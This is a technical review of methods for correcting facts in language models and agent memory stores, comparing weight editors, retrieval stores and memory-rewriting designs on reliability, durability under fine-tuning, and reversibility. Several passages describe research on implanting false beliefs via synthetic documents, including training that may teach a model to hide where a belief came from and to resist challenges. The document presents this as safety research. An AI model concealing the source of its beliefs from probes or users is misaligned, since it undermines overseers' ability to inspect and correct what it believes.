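In the HiEdit study, the ranking of methods after 8,000 corrections depended on the measure. On CounterFact's usual probability test, which even a broken model can pass about half the time, AlphaEdit scored 73.1%, HiEdit 66.5% and ROME 59.3%. When Wang and colleagues required the model's top prediction to match the new answer, HiEdit scored 31.7%, AlphaEdit 11.6% and ROME 1.8%.

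Scores on unrelated questions can also mislead by rising. After StableEdit made 500,000 corrections from WikiBigEdit to a Llama model, the model's score on unrelated questions was 53.8%, compared with 38.9% before editing. More answers matched the dataset, possibly because the corrections had taught the model its short style of answer, but the answers had clearly changed. If locality means that other answers stay as they were, this improvement is also interference.

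The studies' tests of general ability barely overlap. Ma and colleagues used five tasks from GLUE, an older collection of short language tests such as judging whether a film review is positive. They found that models edited with StableEdit performed close to the original through 30,000 corrections. HiEdit also did well on tasks of this kind after 20,000. Ren and colleagues used mathematics problems that need long chains of reasoning, but stopped at 100 corrections. No one in these studies tested extended reasoning after tens of thousands of corrections, even though small distortions would have the most steps to build up in that kind of task.

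### Why protected directions leak

AlphaEdit's projection P should stop side effects on protected facts from accumulating, but P is only an estimate, so a small remainder Pk₀ survives for a protected key k₀. After T edits with changes Δ₁ to Δ_T, the layer's output for the protected key has moved by

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T)Pk₀.

An edit's effect on a protected fact can be too small for any test to detect, yet the combined effect of a thousand such edits can matter. Suppose the remainder is 1% as long as the key, so each edit reaches the protected fact at about 1% of its full strength. If 1,000 edits all push the same way, their combined effect on that fact is ten times that of a full-strength edit. If their directions are random, the combined effect is about a third of that of a full-strength edit.

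The remainder comes partly from the threshold AlphaEdit uses to decide which directions are free to change. It can also grow because AlphaEdit edits several layers in turn. A leak in an early layer changes the keys that reach the next layer, but AlphaEdit computed P there for the old keys.

Ren and colleagues compared answers word for word and found that only 20.7% of unrelated answers were identical to the original model's after a single AlphaEdit correction, and 1.3% after the full sequence. Many of the differences may be harmless rewording, but the drop shows how little of the model's behaviour AlphaEdit's projection preserves.

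### What accumulates in a text store

A text store leaves the weights unchanged, but its performance can also fall as it grows. SCR's score on corrected questions was 97.0% with 10 corrections, 95.0% with 100, 90.8% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. Between 10 corrections and the full dataset, SCR lost about 13 points and AlphaEdit about 14, so SCR's advantage came mostly from starting higher. The larger tests also included more questions, some of which may have been harder, so the growth of the store may not explain the whole decline.

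SCR's score also fell as its store grew, although Ren and colleagues describe its performance as consistent across store sizes. When the system fetched the three best matches, its score on corrected questions fell from 95% with 100 statements in the store to 86% with 1,000. Fetching more than one statement helped, because the right one was often near the top of the list but not first. With 1,000 statements in the store, the score was 76% with one match, 91% with five and 88% with ten.

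Interference also shows up in answers that no correction should affect. SCR's answers to unrelated questions matched the original model's word for word 64.7% of the time with one correction in the store and 46.0% of the time with the full store. SCR's score against the reference answers didn't fall, so most of the changes were probably in wording. GRACE left every unrelated answer identical, but it corrected the answers to almost none of the reworded questions.

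Near-duplicate passages could be a bigger problem in practice, but these experiments don't test them. The store holds one short statement of each fact, whereas a real collection might hold dozens of articles about Norvia's leadership. If the system fetches only the five passages that best match the question, and six nearly identical articles about Ada Lind match better than the announcement about Tom Berg, the announcement never reaches the model. Adding more copies of the announcement would help with that question but displace passages needed to answer other questions.

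It also isn't clear how retrieval compares with the best weight editors at a large scale. Ma and colleagues tested 500,000 corrections, but compared their weight editor only with other weight editors. Ren and colleagues did compare SCR, a retrieval method, with weight editors, but only up to the number of corrections in the ZsRE test set.

### Faster edits or faster answers

Ma and colleagues argue that external memories scale poorly because they take up more space and slow down answers as they grow. When Ren and colleagues increased the store from 100 to 1,000 statements in their test, the answering time rose from 1.67 to 1.75 seconds and memory use didn't measurably change.

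A rough calculation suggests that searching much larger stores would still take little computation. Comparing a question with a million stored vectors of 768 numbers each takes about 1.5 billion arithmetic operations, compared with about 16 billion to generate one token with an 8-billion-parameter model. The vectors would occupy about 3 gigabytes. As long as the system adds a fixed number of passages to the prompt, the computation needed to read them doesn't grow with the store.

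SCR's extra call to the model adds a larger, fixed delay to every question. SCR took about twice as long to answer as the model edited with AlphaEdit, which took 0.83 seconds. However, AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds to make each correction, while SCR took almost no time. Since AlphaEdit saves 0.84 seconds per question, it makes up for the time a correction takes after about 17 questions on any subject. With 1,000 corrections, that would be roughly 15,000 to 17,000 questions, which a busy service could receive in minutes. StableEdit needs only about 0.1 seconds per correction, so it would make up that time almost immediately. For a service with heavy traffic, weight editing therefore uses less computing time, and the case for retrieval depends on how many more of its answers are right.

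## Does a correction hold, and can it be undone?

An operator who corrects a model's answer about who Norvia's chief executive is needs the new answer to hold when users rephrase the question, when someone trains the model further, and when a new model replaces it. The operator also needs a way to undo the correction if it was a mistake.

### Is the old answer gone?

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* tested whether corrections hold by making an edited model choose between its old answer and the new one. The researchers recorded Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to 1,000 ZsRE questions, then used AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit to replace them with the dataset's answers. After editing, they repeated each question with both answers as options, and one version of the test added "I am uncertain" as a third. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question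 but doesn't choose it over the old one. In one example, the edited model wrote "DC Universe" but chose its original answer, "New Gods".

| Model | New answer under teacher forcing | New answer in free generation (exact match) | New answer chosen over the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

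AlphaEdit scored about the same when the model had to choose an answer as when it wrote freely, but RLEdit scored 31 points lower when the model had to choose, and UltraEdit 21 points lower. The answers' probabilities didn't show the problem either. After RLEdit, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model chose it less than half the time.

The test is noisy, because the unedited model chose the new answer a third of the time even though the other option was its own original answer. The new answers were true, so the model may have been able to pick out some that it couldn't produce unprompted. Its score also depended on the format, averaging 38% to 41% with two options and 50% to 51% with three, across several wordings and both orders of the options. The small gains of RLEdit and UltraEdit over the unedited model are therefore uncertain, and the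 paper is inconsistent about them. In its text both methods score below the unedited model, but in its results table they score slightly above. The large gap between writing the new answer and choosing it is harder to dismiss. It might mean that the old fact is still in the weights, or only that these edits don't carry over from open questions to multiple choice. Either would be a problem for users, who ask questions in many formats.

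### What an old article does to an edited model

The researchers then added short passages to the prompt. Some supported the old answer, in the model's own words. Others supported the new answer or a third answer that was false, or were unrelated to the question.

Passages supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's score, the share of times the edited model chose the new answer, from 79.4% to 5.9%. That was below the unedited model's 14.0% with the same passages. RLEdit fell to 15.9% and UltraEdit to 14.5%. Passages supporting the new answer raised every model, edited or not, to between 88% and 94%. With the third answer in the prompt, AlphaEdit's score fell to 53.6%, and the edited models chose "uncertain" more often. Unrelated passages lowered AlphaEdit's score much less than RLEdit's or UltraEdit's.

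So for Norvia, writing Tom Berg into the weights doesn't protect against a search that returns an old article about Ada Lind. If a model also uses retrieval, an operator who edits its weights still has to keep the document store up to date.

### Correcting the same fact again

Facts can change more than once, and operators make mistakes. To simulate both, the researchers edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first writing the correct answers, then replacing them with false ones, and then writing the correct answers again. The table shows how often the model chose the answer from the latest round.

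| Method | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

With AlphaEdit, the same correction worked 79% of the time on a fresh model and 57% of the time when repeated after conflicting edits. The researchers attribute the drop to residue from those edits. But by the third round the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and AlphaEdit gets worse as edits accumulate, regardless of which facts they change. Making the 2,000 extra edits to other facts would show how much of the loss comes from returning to the same ones. UltraEdit nearly regained its first score, though it had little to regain.

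### How firmly does a model hold a correction?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model accept a false statement. They used false statements because these show most clearly whether new information has displaced what the model knew. One of their 24 examples was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The first method was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes varied articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the statement as true. The target model then trains on them as ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents for each statement, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

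The prompted and fine-tuned models usually used the statement without a reminder, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model edited with AlphaEdit usually didn't. Further tests challenged the statement, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the statement for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the statement, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning made almost no difference.

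Fine-tuning worked less well for statements that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classified most of the statements implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true. A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of implanted and genuine facts, classified most of the implanted ones as false. It missed only the most plausible statements implanted by fine-tuning, including all those about events after the model's original training data.

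Norvia's change of leadership is an event of that kind, so it should be among the easier facts to implant. AlphaEdit would also probably do better on it than in this study, where it had to implant a story of several paragraphs as a series of one-sentence edits. A model may be right to abandon a statement in its prompt when told to "answer from common sense, not from what you were taught". This is a problem for operators because users can give such instructions too.

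### Text that a model treats as its own knowledge

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents for every correction is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to fine-tune a model once so that later corrections could go in the prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents covering about a thousand facts, with the matching fact in a special tag before each document. They then used the tag for new facts that were not in the training data. They counted a test as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

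On simple questions, success rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences, the trained model did almost as well as one fine-tuned on that fact alone, but it gave in more easily when a user objected twice. It also did worse on events after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

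To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". Many appeared when the original model handled a false fact from the tag, and few appeared for the trained model. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, raised its scores on most tests, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it might have taught the model only to hide its source.

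The method was built for safety tests, where a model should not notice that the fact came from the prompt. An operator with a true correction would often prefer an answer that cites its source. Still, the study shows that training can make a model rely more firmly on supplied text. At the learning rate the study chose, the correction remained conditional, because the model believed the facts no more than before when the tag was missing. At higher rates, training also stored some of the belief in the weights.

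### Do connected facts change too?

A correction may hold on the question it targets while contradicting the model's other answers. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts in biology, economics, history and physics from broad concepts down to details, such as the year scientists discovered the double helix. They then compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method. Unlearning normally means removing knowledge from a model, but here ReLearn also had to replace the old answer with a new one.

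Editing tended to change too many related facts, while unlearning tended to leave old knowledge in place. When GPT-4o reviewed the models' open-ended answers, it found unwanted changes to related facts in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. Old knowledge that should have gone remained in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. The updated fact contradicted related ones in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after unlearning. As the number of training examples grew, answers to direct questions stopped improving or got worse, while answers to reversed questions still reflected the old fact.

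The broader claims about how updates scale are weaker. Most of the reported accuracies are between about 15% and 35% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. For example, Luo and colleagues count editing's 25% accuracy with ten examples as an advantage over the alternatives, which reached 16.7%. They also say in one passage that editing spreads most from broad concepts, and in another that it spreads most from details. The contrast between the two methods in open-ended answers is more informative than the exact curves.

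### Does an edit survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job after correcting it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models, fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits, and retested the corrections, covering 254 configurations. On the ZsRE dataset, low-rank fine-tuning removed about 29% to 30% of the editing score on average, and full fine-tuning removed 38%.

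Results vary widely between models around these averages. The table shows the share of corrected questions to which each model gave the new answer after 1,000 AlphaEdit corrections from ZsRE and then fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-J | 99% | 82–85% | 99% |
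| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 50–52% | 24% |

Full fine-tuning left the corrections in GPT-J almost untouched but removed most of those in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's corrections usually faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit writes into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite the corrections without hurting performance. This explanation is incomplete, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the directions that the training text uses and should leave the unused ones alone. Low-rank adapters start from random directions, so they can disturb the unused ones. Fine-tuning can also change other layers, so that the key for "Norvia" no longer matches the one the edit was built for.

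Their measurements of internal activity fit the second possibility. An edit produced a small change that began at the edited layers. Fine-tuning produced a larger change at every layer, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well edited facts and facts from a model's original training survive fine-tuning. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, mostly one at a time, and followed each edit with one of four kinds of fine-tuning: on web pages, factual statements, film reviews or instructions. Editing reduced the model's recall of 100 original facts to about 80%, and fine-tuning barely changed that. The model recalled all the edited facts at first but generally lost a larger share of them during fine-tuning, even though it gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%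 and the original ones only about 60%.

ROME's edits were among the least durable after most kinds of fine-tuning, but the most durable after training on factual statements written in the same style as the edits. Wen and Zhang think original knowledge lasts longer because the model learned it from many different phrasings, whereas an edit usually relies on one pattern and a few layers.

### Can an operator protect an edit during training?

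One way to protect an edit in a single layer from later training is to freeze that layer. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, single edits in an early layer survived as often as the model's original facts. Training a small group of layers around the edit did the most damage. But freezing layers limits what the model can learn, and many edits may leave few layers to train.

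By contrast, Cheng and colleagues report that 98% of 100 corrections in Llama 2 survived when they trained every layer, compared with 66% when they trained only the edited layers and 72% when they trained only the unedited layers. With 1,000 corrections, the figures were 90.55%, 57.8% and 60.3%.

But the figures for training every layer, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to the paper's main results for GPT-2 XL. For Llama 2, the main results are 61% to 66% and 52% to 57% after low-rank fine-tuning. If those are the right comparison, training only some layers made little difference. Other tables in the paper are also inconsistent with one another, so its general finding that fine-tuning erodes edits is more trustworthy than its advice about layers. Freezing looks promising for a single edit in a single layer, but it hasn't been shown to work for hundreds of edits spread over several layers.

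### What the model says when a correction fades

When further training erases an edit, the model often doesn't go back to its original answer, whereas an extinguished fear that returns is the original fear. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After they trained the edited model on two passes through a set of web pages, its most probable answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Microsoft, its first choice before the edit, hadn't returned to the top three. Across their results, a model that lost an edit usually gave a related term and seldom the original answer.

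Cheng and colleagues found that a model that loses a correction can return to its original answer or give a new one. After one correction was erased, the model went back to its original answer, "India". Another correction had changed an artist's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". They suggest that the model falls back on a common word of the right kind.

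These cases suggest that the edit added a new answer and also damaged the model's ability to retrieve the old one, but they don't prove that the old fact was gone. Wen and Zhang removed every page that mentioned the original answer from the fine-tuning text, so the text never mentioned Microsoft but might still have mentioned Intel. After a correction fades, a model could therefore name a third executive instead of Berg or Lind. A monitor that checks only for the return of "Ada Lind" would miss this error.

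With a retrieval-time correction, the old answer returns in full when the retrieved text is missing, whereas an extinguished fear often returns only in part. The passages that led edited models to return to their old answers are a poor match for any form of recovery in animals, because they contained those answers and the model could have copied them without remembering anything.

### Compression and replacement

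Before deployment, developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wen and Zhang tested what this does to edits. Rounding adds noise to a small edit but doesn't systematically remove it. If the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.01, for example, and an edit raises many weights by 0.001 each, about one weight in ten crosses a rounding boundary and rises by 0.01. The others don't change, so the average change is still 0.001. Li and Chu's finding that MEMIT's updates work with 80% of their entries missing also suggests some tolerance. Developers can easily check whether the noise matters for a particular model by repeating the reliability test after compression.

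A weight edit is computed for one model's weights, so it does not work on a replacement with different weights. The operator has to keep a list of the corrections and apply them again to the new model. GRACE's stored keys cannot be reused either, because they record the old model's internal activity. SERAC's list of corrections and its gate could both carry over, because the list is plain text and the gate does not depend on the main model's internals.

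A text correction also carries over to the next model unchanged, but it may not have the same effect. Models differ in how readily they follow supplied text, so the operator should test the correction again. The correction may also be out of date. If Norvia appoints a third chief executive and the new model learns this in training, a leftover note about Tom Berg could override the right answer. The operator should therefore date each text correction and review it whenever the model changes.

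### Undoing an edit with another edit

The surest way to undo a weight edit is to restore a saved copy of the original weights. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested undoing edits without such a copy. They edited facts from CounterFact, then used the same method to write the original answers back. They call a model reversible to the extent that its behaviour returns to what it was before the edits, even if its weights don't.

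ROME's equation shows why the second edit isn't an exact inverse. Let v° be the value that the method finds when it searches for a vector that produces "Ada Lind". If the key k is the same both times, the twice-edited matrix is

W″ = W + (v° − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The value for "Tom Berg" has dropped out, but W″ equals W only if v° equals Wk, the layer's original output. The search only looks for a vector that makes "Ada Lind" highly probable, and that vector need not be Wk.

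After ROME and MEMIT edits were reversed, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J ranked the original answer above the edited one in 98.9% to 99.9% of cases, and in 96.1% to 98.3% of cases when the prompts were reworded. The models' ability to predict ordinary text typically changed by less than 0.1%.

ROME failed badly on the same four facts out of 1,000 in both models. All four were about places, such as the twin cities of Chicago and Moscow. The first edit ruined the model's ability to predict text, and the reversal didn't repair it. For two facts, it made the damage much worse. MEMIT had no such failures.

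A third method, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J, gave misleadingly good results when reversed. The model preferred the right answer for only 10% of questions about similar subjects after the edit, and for 99% after the reversal. But those questions share the original answer. If the edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the similar questions concern other French speakers, and a model trained hard on "French" will answer them correctly whether or not it has recovered. The reversal seems to have overshot, since the model's typical perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, was 2% above the original after the edit and 8% above it after the reversal.

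Caddeo and colleagues tested reversal only after a single edit or a single batch. In a long sequence, even subtracting the exact matrix that an editor added for Norvia wouldn't undo that edit cleanly. ROME would have computed a later correction for another company from weights that already included the Norvia edit. If 60% of the Norvia change had reached that company, subtracting the matrix would leave the later correction off by that 60%.

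### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Someone who downloads an edited model may have neither the original weights nor a record of the edits, and some of the edits may be malicious. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove selected edits while keeping the rest, assuming that a detector has already identified the facts to reverse.

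Earlier work had found that edits are concentrated in a matrix's strongest directions. The method therefore splits the edited matrix into a part with the r largest singular values and a remainder:

W = UᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ + W_res.

Deleting the first part would remove nearly all the edits, good and bad. Jiang and colleagues instead multiply each entry of Uᵣ and Vᵣ by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1, then rescale the columns to their original lengths and rebuild the matrix. They train the gates so that the model's next-word probabilities on the chosen facts match those of a model with the whole first part deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last token of the subject's name. This works only if different edits depend mostly on different entries.

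The researchers made 100 edits and reversed 50. They also tried a simpler alternative, using AlphaEdit to push the chosen facts toward the same target. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Reversed facts are scored by how often the model's next token matches the original model's, and kept facts by how often it matches the edited model's.

| Edits made with | Dataset | Reversed facts, before reversal | Reversed facts, gates | Reversed facts, AlphaEdit | Kept facts, gates | Kept facts, AlphaEdit |
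|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | CounterFact | 28% | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| ROME | ZsRE | 3% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| AlphaEdit | CounterFact | 26% | 50% | 51% | 57% | 79% |
| AlphaEdit | ZsRE | 5% | 41% | 40% | 49% | 46% |

Selective reversal worked fairly well for ROME's edits and poorly for AlphaEdit's, where it changed about half of the facts it was meant to keep. The gates had no consistent advantage over editing again. On GPT-2 XL, the gates restored 96% of the CounterFact facts chosen for reversal after ROME edits, but kept only 74% of the others. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits are separable when there aren't too many of them. On Llama 3, this holds much better for edits to one layer than for edits spread over several.

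### Deleting a stored correction

A correction is much easier to remove when it is stored outside the model's original weights. Caddeo and colleagues describe SoLA, which gives each edit its own low-rank adapter and a router that controls when the adapter is used. Disabling the adapter restores the original behaviour without further training. Deleting an entry from GRACE's table also restores the original behaviour on the questions that entry covered, and deleting a sentence from a text store removes it from every later prompt.

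A correction is easier to delete if the store keeps it separate from the others. GRACE merges nearby corrections that have the same answer, so deleting one entry could cancel several corrections. WISE combines its corrections in a single copied matrix, which an operator can switch off as a whole but can't easily divide. MEMOIR's corrections share columns, so deleting the mask for Norvia would stop the system from matching questions to that correction but leave its numbers in the matrix, where they could still affect other corrections. A store that keeps each correction in its own entry is therefore better for an operator who expects to withdraw them one at a time, even if it takes more space.

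## What happens when a memory store is rewritten each time it is used?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks, often across many conversations. Its weights stay fixed, so it usually keeps searchable notes in a store outside the model. Most systems change these notes only when new information arrives, as ERASE does with its document store. Several recent designs also change the store after each use, and their papers cite reconsolidation as the model. In these designs, asking an agent "Who runs Norvia?" may change its notes about Norvia.

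### REALM changes the links between memories

*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes one of these designs, REALM, which stores memories as a graph. Each node holds an entity, event, episode or fact, and each link has a type, a description and a weight between 0 and 1. When a question arrives, REALM finds nodes whose text matches it, follows links from them to other nodes, and gives the model at most ten nodes. It chooses which links to follow by scoring each one. The link's weight counts for 40% of the score and the match between its description and the search counts for 60%, before any penalty for dates.

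After the model has answered, it reviews the question, the answer and the retrieved part of the graph. It judges which nodes helped and which misled, and proposes changes to the links between them, each with a confidence c between 0 and 1. A new link starts with a weight of 0.8c. For an existing link with weight w, the rule is

w ← w + c(1 − w) to strengthen it, and

w ← w − c(w − w_min) to weaken it,

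where w_min is the lowest weight allowed. Suppose a link has a weight of 0.5, the minimum is 0.1 and the confidence is 0.6. Strengthening the link raises its weight to 0.8, and doing so again raises it to 0.92. Weakening it from 0.5 lowers it to 0.26. Song and colleagues argue that this rule protects the graph from isolated retrievals. It does keep every weight within its limits, but one mistaken update with a confidence of 1 takes a link straight to the minimum.

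REALM's instructions for this step forbid the model from deleting links or changing a node's text. A stored statement that Ada Lind runs Norvia therefore stays in the store unchanged, however many questions are asked. REALM can weaken the links that lead to the statement, but a question about Norvia's chief executive can still match its text directly. This design is closer to the theory that amnesia comes from lost access than to the theory that the brain rewrites the memory. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly lowers the retrieval weight of memories that an attacker may have planted, instead of deleting them.

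### How much do the link updates help?

Song and colleagues tested REALM on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversation histories. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 75.97% | 65.11% |
| REALM without link updates after use | 73.96% | 62.98% |
| Best other system | 68.80% | 63.80% |

On LoCoMo, the updates account for about 2 points of REALM's 7-point lead, and most of the lead comes from how it builds and searches the graph. On LongMemEval, the updates add 2.13 points, and REALM would have finished behind the best other system without them. That gain equals ten questions if 470 remained after the researchers removed the unanswerable ones, as the percentages imply. The researchers give no margin of error for either gain.

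The LongMemEval test also favoured the updates. Each history comes with only one question, so there are no earlier questions to learn from. Song and colleagues had language models write one to six practice questions from the session that contained the answer, and ran those first. A deployed agent can't practise on the passage it is about to need. LoCoMo is a fairer test because the system can learn from the benchmark's own earlier questions, and shuffling the questions made little difference to the score. But REALM found 85% of LoCoMo's supporting evidence among its starting nodes, before it had followed any link, so the weights had limited room to help.

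### Designs that rewrite the notes themselves

*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that changes the content of memories. Retrieving a memory opens it to revision for 60 minutes by default. If new information arrives in that time, the system blends it into the memory, with a strength that depends on confidence, recency and how much the two conflict. Blending might suit a gradual change in a user's tastes, but it doesn't suit replacing one name with another, such as Ada Lind with Tom Berg, because there is no intermediate value.

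The time limit is also arbitrary, since software can edit a note at any moment. If the press release about Berg arrives two hours after the last question about Norvia, the window for revising the note has closed, even though the note is still wrong. On LongMemEval, the system scored 75.8% with this mechanism and 76.8% without it. The difference is within the margin of error, and the benchmark avoids contradictions between sessions, so the mechanism had almost nothing to revise. Kerestecioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test the mechanism's value.

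ZenBrain uses prediction-error thresholds instead of a time limit. When the error triggers a revision, ZenBrain makes a selective edit if the error is below 0.3 and otherwise integrates the new information into the old entry. It calculates the error as a Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct items across the two texts that appear in both. If the items are words, a paraphrase can produce a larger error than a changed fact. "Ada Lind is the chief executive of Norvia" and "Tom Berg is the chief executive of Norvia" share six of ten distinct words, so the error is 0.4. Changing the first sentence to "Norvia is run by Ada Lind", which has the same meaning, gives an error of 0.6. ZenBrain can add 0.2 for a contradiction, but no part of the system uses this option.

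The October 2026 version of *ZenBrain* corrects earlier claims and reports more serious faults, which leave operators without the safeguards the design describes. The engine should save a copy of each memory before changing it, but it tries to write to database columns that don't exist, so it saves nothing. The rollback function marks a revision as reversed without restoring the old text. ZenBrain also defines thresholds that should make some types of memory harder to overwrite, but the update code never reads them.

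*HiMem* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter condition for rewriting. It keeps one store of conversation episodes, which it never alters, and another of short notes drawn from them. It searches the notes first, then the episodes if the model judges the notes insufficient to answer the question. It revises the notes only if the episodes contain the answer, adding, updating or deleting a note depending on how the new information relates to the existing ones.

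This condition prevents revisions without evidence, but it detects missing notes better than wrong ones. A note that Lind runs Norvia appears sufficient to answer the question, so nothing would prompt HiMem to check a later conversation in which the user mentioned Berg.

### How repeated updating damages useful notes

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solved tasks, wrote down general lessons and kept revising those lessons over a long period. The clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

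The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any notes. The model then went through them repeatedly, updating its lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution in front of it. After ten rounds it solved only about 54% of them, so it failed about 46% of the puzzles it had previously solved. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show that this was the success rate.)

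As a control, GPT-5.4 drew its lessons from all 19 solutions in one pass, and in the original run its score stayed at or near 100%. The one-pass notes and the continually updated notes were based on the same correct solutions, so bad source material can't explain the difference in scores. Ten repeats gave a smaller gap, averaging 70.0% with the one-pass notes and 55.8% with the continually updated ones. The fall from 100% therefore exaggerates the damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky.

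A larger test gives a better estimate. It used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes in at least five of ten runs.

| Notes | Average score | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, the average had barely changed, but the model failed every attempt at a third of the puzzles and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes seem to have made it more reliable on some puzzles but led it away from the solution to others. Nine more rounds lowered the average by about 17 points, and how the researchers selected the puzzles can't explain that drop.

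### Do stronger models manage their notes better?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also gave four recent models full control of their own notes, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete them. They tested each model on 50 puzzles at intervals during 400 updates.

| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
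| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four ended below their best score. Some of the decline was probably chance, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, and a single puzzle changes the score by two points. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 11 puzzles each, which is harder to attribute to luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, so continual updating doesn't always make notes worthless.

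Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered scores by less than four points, so the length of the notes wasn't the main problem. An automatic search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss on the 19 puzzles, raising the score from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found instructed the model to treat the notes as a tentative hint and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

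### Which part of the update does the damage?

To find the cause, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its notes after every puzzle. The table shows its scores after 400 updates. Without notes, it averaged 38.6%.

| What the model could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes | 64.0% |
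| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles, without writing lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting notes in place the most damaging single step, but their results don't clearly support this. Banning it raised scores by 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs that allowed it. Hiding the earlier notes as well raised scores by another 20 points. A faulty note can evidently spoil later ones even if the model never edits it, because the model reads it while writing them. The benefit of hiding notes depended on how often the model updated them. When it did so after every eight puzzles, hiding the earlier notes slightly lowered the scores the researchers could measure.

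The last row has the simplest explanation, which is that a solved puzzle still contains every detail that a summary might leave out. In a simulated household, GPT-5.4 mini completed 91.1% of tasks when it had a separate record of each earlier task, shortened but never merged with the others. With three methods that write general lessons, it completed 57.1% to 75.3%, and without memory it completed 51.6%. But on tasks involving everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one of the lesson-writing methods and at most 70% with records.

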